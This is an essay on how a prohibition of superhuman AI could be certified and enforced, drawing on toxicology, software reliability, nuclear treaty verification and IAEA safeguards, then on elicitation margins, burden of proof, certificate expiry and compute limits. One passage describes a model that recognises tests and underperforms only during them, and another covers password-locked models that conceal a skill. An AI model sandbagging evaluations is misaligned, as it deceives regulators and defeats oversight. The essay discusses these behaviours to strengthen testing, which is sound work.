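The original factors were largely a matter of judgement. Toxicologists later compared the sensitivity of different species, and of individuals within a species, and found that a factor of ten was enough for most of the chemicals they examined. If each factor of ten covers 95% of cases, the combined factor of 100 covers about 99%, assuming the differences are independent, normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and centred on no difference.

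But the factors can fail, as thalidomide showed by causing severe birth defects in humans at doses far below those that harmed rats. To set a factor for elicitation, an AI evaluator would need a similar record of how much later work had raised models' first scores. Some cases are discouraging, such as Project Naptime's 14-fold improvement on GPT-4 Turbo's first score. Multiplying also makes little sense for percentage scores, which can't exceed 100%, though it makes more sense for time horizons, which have no maximum.

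A small study can also make a chemical look safer than it is. If none of ten animals shows an effect, the dose could still harm up to 26% of such animals, at 95% confidence. If none of 50 does, the upper limit is about 6%. Yet under the traditional method, a company that tested ten animals could get the same legal dose as one that tested 50, or a higher one if its study missed the harm.

Many toxicologists now prefer a *benchmark dose*. They fit a curve to the results at several doses, estimate the dose that would harm, say, 10% of the animals, and use the lower confidence limit of that estimate. A smaller study usually gives a lower limit, so the company has a reason to do a better one. Poor testing should likewise make an AI certificate harder to obtain.

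Engineers sometimes build in a margin by testing a product under more stress than it will face in use. Testers could similarly give an AI system ten times the computing budget that customers will have. This would provide a margin against larger budgets but not against a better harness.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers who build flight-control software also have to prove that it will almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take if the chance of failure had to be one in a billion for each ten-hour mission. Such software would fail about once every ten billion hours on average, so a tester would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

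Some engineers had hoped to save time by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

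A long run without failures helps less than people may expect. If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about it, a standard calculation gives the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours as

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. The paper also cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 discussion of this problem. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli also allow for exceptions, such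 as a program that handles one input a month, which would take only 16 days to test if each input took a tenth of a second.

AI systems are in some ways easier to test than flight software, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A limit of one in a million requires three million attempts. If each attempt took an hour, 10,000 copies could finish in 300 hours. At $10 per attempt, the test would cost $30 million, which a large AI company could afford.

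The difference in inputs is a bigger obstacle. Flight software gets its inputs from sensors and pilots, and engineers can record typical flights and replay them. People who want to misuse an AI system will search for the inputs that work best, so evaluators can learn little from typical use about what those people will find.

Engineers also use evidence other than tests. They keep designs simple, change as little as possible from a trusted earlier version, and prove mathematically that parts of a program do what they should. None of this helps much with a large AI model, whose own developers don't understand in detail how it works.

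A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will be reliable. If a method has produced eight sufficiently reliable programs in a row, and nobody knows anything else about it, the same style of calculation gives a 90% chance that the ninth will be reliable too. This assumes that the ninth resembles the first eight, but a new AI model may differ greatly from the ones its developer assessed correctly before.

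Another approach is to have several teams write the same program independently, so that one version can correct another's mistakes. Experiments cast doubt on the assumption that the versions fail independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, three evaluation teams that use the same harness could all miss the same ability.

Strigini was still writing about false confidence more than 30 years later. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) considers why expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident probabilities "are so often wrong".

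### Nuclear explosions and missing plutonium

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapon tests of more than 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the other's tests from distant earthquake detectors. Seismologists related the magnitude of the tremor, $m$, to the yield of the explosion, $Y$, with a formula of the form

$$m = a + b\log_{10} Y,$$

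where $a$ and $b$ depend on the test site.

American scientists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, but the rock there absorbs more of the tremor than the rock at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looked larger than one of the same yield in Nevada. If the difference is 0.3 units of magnitude and $b$ is 0.75, a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 375 kilotons. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the government hadn't allowed enough for the difference in rock.

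More detectors would not have removed this error, because they would all have relied on the wrong value of $a$. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site from close by, which gave both sides reference points for the distant measurements. A new protocol then gave each side the right to make close measurements of the other's larger tests, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

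The close measurements were also more precise. The US government put the uncertainty of its seismic estimates at about a factor of two, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons could appear to be anything from 75 to 300. It claimed an uncertainty of about 30% for close measurements, so the same test could appear to be anything from 115 to 195. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Advocates of an AI prohibition would find it hard to accept such a rule if they think a single superhuman system could be disastrous.

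The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a different problem, because the government it inspects may be hiding something. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group recommended values in 1977 for four detection goals: a significant quantity of material, a time within which to detect its loss, a probability of detection and a probability of a false alarm. The agency accepted the values as provisional guidelines, not requirements, and later included them in its *Safeguards Glossary*, whose latest edition is IAEA (2022).

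For plutonium, the significant quantity is 8 kilograms, which is roughly the amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

Currie's calculation shows how hard it is to detect such a loss by measurement alone. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors can raise an alarm only when about 132 kilograms or more seem to be missing. They would reliably detect only losses of 263 kilograms or more, which is 33 times the significant quantity of 8 kilograms. To reliably detect a loss of 8 kilograms, they would have to reduce the standard error to about 0.03%. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

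Random inspection works better when the material is in separate containers. If each of 100 containers holds one kilogram, a government has to empty eight of them to obtain a significant quantity. Inspectors who open 25 at random have a 91% chance of finding at least one empty container, because the government doesn't know which ones they will choose.

A model that recognises tests could defeat this kind of inspection by underperforming only during them. Testers could make this harder by randomly sampling the model's real work for customers, or by disguising tests as such work. To hide an ability, the model would then have to underperform for customers too. But real work shows the ability only if a customer's task requires it, and the regulator would have to let people use the system before certifying it.

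### Where AI evaluation falls short

These methods work best when the object being tested doesn't change, the measured quantity is clearly linked to the harm, and testers know the typical size of their errors and can check their instruments against samples of known value.

AI models partly meet the requirement for a stable object. A developer can copy a model's weights exactly, so two copies of a model are more alike than two diodes. But people use a model in a harness, and either can change after the test, so a certificate would have to cover both and lapse when either changed.

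Testers know the distribution of random errors well, but they have only scattered examples of elicitation gaps, and the usual formulas can mislead them. For instance, if nine retests raise a model's score by two points each and a tenth raises it by 40, the average gain is 5.8 points and the standard deviation is 12. Someone who assumed a normal distribution would set the 95% upper limit at about 26 points and expect a gain of 40 or more about once in 450 retests, although it happened once in these ten.

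The connection to harm is weakest for benchmark scores. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough to make a bomb whoever owns it, and toxicologists can study how the damage from mercury grows with the dose. Nobody has a comparable curve relating scores on mathematics problems to the chance of a disaster. The success rate at a dangerous act, such as breaking into a power company's network, is much more closely connected to harm. Testers can measure that rate on a copy of the network, but the result covers only that act.

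### Models with known abilities as reference samples

Reference samples are the easiest of these for AI evaluators to adopt. OIML gives the example of a laboratory that tests farm animals for nandrolone, a banned steroid that some animals produce naturally. The legal threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory adds roughly that amount to ten samples that contain none, then measures them. The measurements have no significant systematic error and a standard deviation of 0.20, so the laboratory can set its threshold for suspicion at 2.37 with 95% confidence.

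Researchers can do something similar with models. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers know the skill is there, so they can check whether someone without the password can bring it out. Further training on a few good examples often recovered the skill fully.

A regulator could use this to measure an evaluation team's detection limit. It would train a series of models with different levels of a hidden skill, mix them with models that lack it, and give them to the team without saying which were which. The detection limit would be the lowest level of the skill that the team found at least 95% of the time. As with the elicitation forecasts, 59 successes out of 59 at a given level would show with 95% confidence that the team meets that standard. The team's results on the models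 without the skill would show how often it raised false alarms.

The reference models would have to resemble the systems under test. In chemistry, other ingredients in a real sample can suppress a signal that is easy to find in pure water. Likewise, a skill that researchers lock with a password may be easier to recover than one that a model conceals on its own, or one that appears only with a harness nobody has written yet. So a team could find every hidden skill in the reference models and still miss one in a new system.

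If general superhuman systems are illegal, testers can't use one as a reference sample, but narrow superhuman programs could replace it in a few fields. For example, a tester could secretly connect a language model to a superhuman chess engine and see whether the evaluation team discovers how well it plays. This would test whether the team can find a hidden skill in chess, but not in law or chemistry, where no such program exists.

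People could serve as reference samples for part of the test. A regulator could ask some of the best human experts to do the tasks through the same text interface as the AI system, with the same tools and marking, and without telling the markers whose work they are marking. The experts should score at the superhuman line. If they scored well below it, the regulator would know that the tasks, the interface or the marking was making the test understate ability. This check wouldn't detect a harness that discards a model's memory, because the human experts would still remember what they had done.

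## What confidence and margin a prohibition could demand

A legislature could turn these methods into a single rule. Let $U$ be the upper limit of a system's measured capability, at whatever confidence the law requires, and let $L$ be the superhuman line. The regulator multiplies $U$ by an allowance $e$ for the elicitation gap, and by an allowance $r$ for improvements that people will find while the certificate is valid. The system passes only if

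$$U \times e \times r < L.$$

For percentage scores the regulator would have to add points instead of multiplying.

### One system under the rule

Suppose, for illustration, that a law sets the superhuman threshold at tasks that take a skilled person one working month, or 167 hours, and measures systems by METR's 50% time horizon. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with an upper limit of about 60.

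Opus 4.6 passes if the product of $e$ and $r$ is 2, which gives 120 hours, and fails if it is 3, which gives 180 hours. The verdict changes at a product of about 2.8, and nobody has measured elicitation gaps well enough to tell whether the right allowance is above or below that.

The 60-hour upper limit is also open to dispute. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so both that limit and the line are outside the tested range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also shows how much the result depends on the analyst's choices. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%. If the upper limit for Opus 4.6 fell by the same 35%, it would be 39 hours, and the model would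 pass even with an allowance of 4.

However, the same alternative curves raise recent models' 80% time horizons by up to 100%. A developer would therefore prefer these curves if the law used the 50% horizon but oppose them if it used the 80% horizon. The regulator should choose the tasks, the curve and the success rate before anyone sees the results.

The rule uses the upper limit rather than the estimate, so a weak test counts against the developer, as with a benchmark dose in toxicology. METR's first upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 20 hours 25 minutes. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs* quotes METR as doubting that this reflected the model's actual capabilities, because the suite had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit. The enlarged suite of January 2026 lowered the limit to about 12 hours, which raised the largest allowance with which the same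 model could pass from about 8 to almost 14.

### What the two errors cost

The confidence that the law requires should depend on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that, after considering all the evidence, the regulator thinks there is a probability $P$ that a system is at or above the line. If a false clearance is $k$ times as costly as a false alarm, certifying the system is the better choice only when

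$$P < \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

The usual 5% threshold corresponds to treating a false clearance as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio might be about right for a faulty kitchen appliance, but it is low for something that could kill many people.

To turn $P$ into a margin, the regulator also needs to know how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the regulator has a best estimate of the longest time horizon that anyone could get out of a system while the certificate lasts. Suppose also that the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two. With the line at 167 hours, the results are:

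| Cost of a false clearance, in false alarms | Highest acceptable $P$ | Margin below the line | Highest estimate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 3.1 times | 53 hours |
| 99 | 1% | 5.0 times | 33 hours |
| 999 | 0.1% | 8.5 times | 20 hours |
| 999,999 | one in a million | 27 times | 6 hours |

The amount of uncertainty matters even more than the costs. If the standard deviation were a factor of four, the margin for 5% would rise from 3.1 times to 9.8, and the highest passing estimate would fall from 53 hours to 17. Good research on elicitation gaps could therefore affect what a law permits more than agreement about how dangerous superhuman systems are.

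The last row also depends on the most extreme errors, for which there are no data. A regulator who accepts only a one-in-a-million risk would rely mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

The margin needed also depends on how many certificates a regulator issues. If it issues 200, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one false clearance is 87%. To keep that chance at 1%, each certificate could have only about a 0.005% chance of being wrong, which would require a margin of about 15 times.

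Supporters of prohibition generally think $k$ is very large. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares the threat to nuclear war in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. Before the first nuclear test, he writes, scientists calculated that the explosion was extraordinarily unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has made a similarly reassuring calculation for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Aguirre argues that rushing could entirely prevent the benefits that waiting would only delay, though he accepts that slower medical progress is a real drawback.

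Critics can reply that most false clearances might do no harm. A system could be slightly better than the best humans at many tasks without being able, or inclined, to cause a disaster. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarises a related point by Luca Righetti about narrower tests, that a model that answers biology questions correctly can't necessarily help a non-expert make a biological weapon. If only one in 1,000 systems above the line would cause a disaster, the average harm from a false clearance is about a thousandth of the harm from that disaster. A thousandth of the harm from human extinction is still enormous, so this reply works best against people who expect smaller disasters.

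### Useful systems below the line

Any margin prohibits some systems that the law is meant to allow. In the illustration, an allowance of 3 means a system's upper limit has to be below about 56 hours. If the upper limit is five times the estimate, as it was for Opus 4.6, the estimate has to be below 11 hours, a fifteenth of the line. With an interval as tight as the one for Opus 4.5, the estimate could be as high as 24 hours.

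This is a serious problem for Aguirre's proposal, because he wants general systems to stay legal up to the human level, and the margin would prohibit many of them. The legislature could raise the line to allow them, but then systems above the original line could pass too.

If a developer fails because the test was too small, it might pass a larger one within weeks. METR says that running its tasks on one model typically takes at least one to two weeks. But if the developer fails because the allowance for elicitation is large, more testing of the same kind won't help. The developer would have to wait until researchers had enough evidence to justify a smaller allowance.

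### Who has to prove what

In the doubtful range, whether a model is legal depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator has to prove that Opus 4.6 is above the line, it needs a lower limit of at least 167 hours. The model's estimate is only 12 hours, so the model is legal. If the developer has to prove that the model is below the line, with an allowance of 3, the developer fails and the model is illegal on the same evidence.

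Scholefield and colleagues, who review proposals for AI treaties, describe both approaches. Righetti wants tests with results clear enough to persuade policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could use it to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted a treaty on dangerous AI, want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do. Ideally, developers would show that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but the two concede that nobody can do this yet and would accept broader risk assessments in the meantime.

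AISI has said that evaluations can't currently certify that a system is safe. If they also can't certify that a system near the superhuman line is below it, a law that puts the burden of proof on developers would prohibit every system near the line. Many advocates would be happy with that result, but legislators should know before they vote that the law would have this effect.

The European Union's AI Act divides the burden of proof between developers and the European Commission. It places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*, which mainly means models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risk. If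 the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

This arrangement doesn't require the regulator to prove anything about capability at first, because developers can count operations fairly accurately. It also allows exceptions for older models. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its draft treaty, developers had trained about 30 models with more than $10^{25}$ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A developer whose model has fallen far behind the leaders has a good argument for an exception.

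A developer would find it much harder to rebut a presumption that a system is superhuman than to rebut the European presumption. The European definition compares a model with other models, which can take the same tests in the same harness, so some errors affect both sides. A comparison with the best humans also requires human baselines, and old models wouldn't become exempt just because newer ones were better. A developer who fails to rebut the European presumption has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, whereas under a prohibition the developer couldn't sell it at all.

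### Independent testers

Developers know their own models best, and some claim that this helps them get better results in tests. But a developer seeking a certificate that its system is below superhuman level has an incentive to get worse results, so an independent tester should have the final say.

Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to divide testing between private and public bodies. Private auditors would run routine benchmarks, which need only ordinary customer access. Public bodies with security clearances would test for critical risks, which may require access to a model's weights and the ability to fine-tune it. Public bodies would be better suited to certifying systems near the superhuman line, because a tester who can't fine-tune a model has to leave a larger margin for capabilities that testing failed to elicit.

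Those bodies would need legal powers. Browne notes that AISI tests companies' models only on a voluntary basis. Under an international agreement, countries would probably also have to accept each other's results, because developers may refuse to give a foreign government full access. The United States might then have to trust a Chinese finding that a Chinese system is below the line, and China would have to do the same for American systems.

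### Certificates for limited tools, scope or autonomy

A certificate could cover a product with stated tools and uses, rather than everything people might do with the underlying model. In the illustration, a regulator might use an allowance of 2 for a product on the developer's own servers and 3 for a model whose weights anyone can download. Opus 4.6 would then be legal as a hosted product but illegal to release for download.

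Aguirre would be stricter. He thinks regulators should assume that people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model, and that even closed models will spread unless their security is very strong. On that assumption, most products would need the larger allowance too.

A developer could also try to show that a system is narrow or passive instead of showing that it is less capable than the best humans. Aguirre's regulatory tiers depend on how many of his three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) are strong in a system:

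| Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| Two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm |

The safety case in the last row also has to cover, for example, a shutdown switch that nobody can remove. A further tier prohibits all systems above Aguirre's limits on computing power.

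Narrowness is the easiest of the three to certify, because much of the evidence comes from a system's design. DeepMind's AlphaFold takes in protein sequences and predicts the proteins' structures, so nobody needs to test it for unrelated abilities such as drafting contracts. A narrow system can still be dangerous, and Aguirre would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were also passive.

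Low autonomy is harder to certify in a general model, because Aguirre's definition of "passive" requires a system to stay very limited in its ability to act even after modest modification. The elicitation gap therefore applies to autonomy too, since a test may find less autonomy than the system could show after such modification.

His definition of "weak" may have a loophole. Roughly, a system is weak if it is below human expert level at the tasks it is *intended* for, so a developer might list only tasks that the system does badly. A regulator could close the loophole by choosing the tasks itself.

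### Expiry and retesting

An unchanged model can become more useful as people find better ways to use it, so a certificate should expire. Suppose new techniques double the same model's time horizon each year. The allowance $r$ is then about 1.2 for a three-month certificate, 1.4 for six months and 2 for a year. If the allowance for elicitation is 2, Opus 4.6 passes for a three-month certificate, at 143 hours, but fails for a six-month one, at about 170 hours. Shorter certificates would therefore let a regulator permit more systems without accepting more risk.

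This works only if the developer can withdraw the system when the certificate expires. For downloadable weights, $r$ would have to cover all the years in which someone might use them.

If certificates expire often, testing must also be fast. METR's review of Anthropic's August ruling on automated research appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered, by which time a three-month certificate would have expired.

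A certificate should end as soon as the developer trains the system further. If the time horizon of a developer's models doubles every four months, a one-year certificate that covered upgrades would need an eightfold allowance for those gains alone.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set an early precedent for regular retesting. Anthropic committed to testing a model during training each time its *effective compute* (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) quadrupled, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

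Anthropic's policy included a safety buffer. The company aimed to design its tests so that a model would trigger them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the company expected real danger. A model that barely avoided triggering them could quadruple its effective compute before the next test and still be at two-thirds of the dangerous amount. The company could therefore keep training the model while evaluating it.

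A sixfold buffer in computation doesn't guarantee any particular margin in capability, because a model might gain a lot or a little from that much extra training. It also doesn't protect against a better harness, which can raise performance without any training. The tests every three months were meant to catch those gains, and in October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version relies on regular risk reports and drops the company's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The change shows that a developer can loosen its own rules quickly. A legislature could also loosen a statutory interval or buffer, but it would normally have to do so in public and with a vote.

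### Limits on computing power

A law could avoid most of these difficulties by limiting computation instead of capability. The number of operations used in training is fairly easy to count and doesn't change when someone writes a better prompt. Aguirre would start with caps of $10^{27}$ operations for training and $10^{20}$ operations per second for running a system. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much stricter and bans new training above $10^{24}$ operations. Training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and MIRI adds that further training of existing models could use at most $10^{23}$.

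Other treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating models at between $10^{21}$ and $10^{25}$ operations. These thresholds have different purposes, but the lowest is a million times smaller than Aguirre's cap. No known relationship between computation and danger determines the right number.

To stop secret training, the MIRI draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might have that many. Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) describes an earlier draft with a limit of eight H100s.

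If each chip performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, 16 of them take 18 days to reach $10^{22}$ operations and about five years to reach $10^{24}$. A hidden group of chips at the limit therefore could not train a prohibited model quickly. Several hidden groups working together would be faster, so inspectors still have to find them. Scher thinks inspectors could easily detect large data centres, which use as much electricity as a town, but he is less sure about small ones.

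The main objection is that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations to train today would take $10^{22}$ in a little over four years. The hidden group of 16 chips could then train it in 18 days instead of five years. A single discovery can also provide roughly two years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate from the same research.

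Regulators could keep lowering the limits. Miotti and Wasil propose a review at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, suggest one every couple of months. With a threefold improvement each year, an annual review requires a margin of a factor of 3, while a review every two months requires a factor of only 1.2. But the limits would eventually cover ordinary computers. Aguirre accepts that computation might become largely irrelevant as a measure, in which case governments would need rules based on risk or capability instead.

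Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research into better algorithms, because they argue that AI could keep progressing through algorithms if only chips were limited. They hope the restrictions would have little effect outside AI, but many researchers would strongly object, and a government would have to check what people were working on as well as what they built. Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

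A limit on training also doesn't control how much computation people use when they run a model. Aguirre's limit on operations per second would slow a system down, but the system could still work on a problem for longer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models that improve with more computation when they are run could weaken their agreement.

Compute limits can produce even more false alarms than a capability test with a wide margin. GPT-4 took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train, so the MIRI draft would prohibit training a similar model the same way today. Yet GPT-4's time horizon was only 3.5 minutes, almost 3,000 times shorter than the illustrative line of 167 hours. The draft does allow people to keep using existing models, and it makes exceptions for narrow purposes such as medicine.

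Scher defends stopping this early by comparing AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where a driver who can't see the edge should brake well before it. Aguirre's cap leaves far more room for useful systems, but he admits that a limit on computation is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless the limit is quite low, so he also wants strict liability and safety cases.

Capability tests would still be useful under the MIRI draft. An international technical body would test new models and use the results to update the limits on training. In an emergency, it could change key thresholds for up to 30 days without approval from the agreement's governing council, initially the United States and China. To lower a limit, the body would only have to show that a model trained with little computation can do something dangerous, and a test in which the model does it is good evidence. Raising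 a limit would be harder to justify, because the body would have to show that models trained with more computation can't do anything dangerous, and it would again need an allowance for elicitation.
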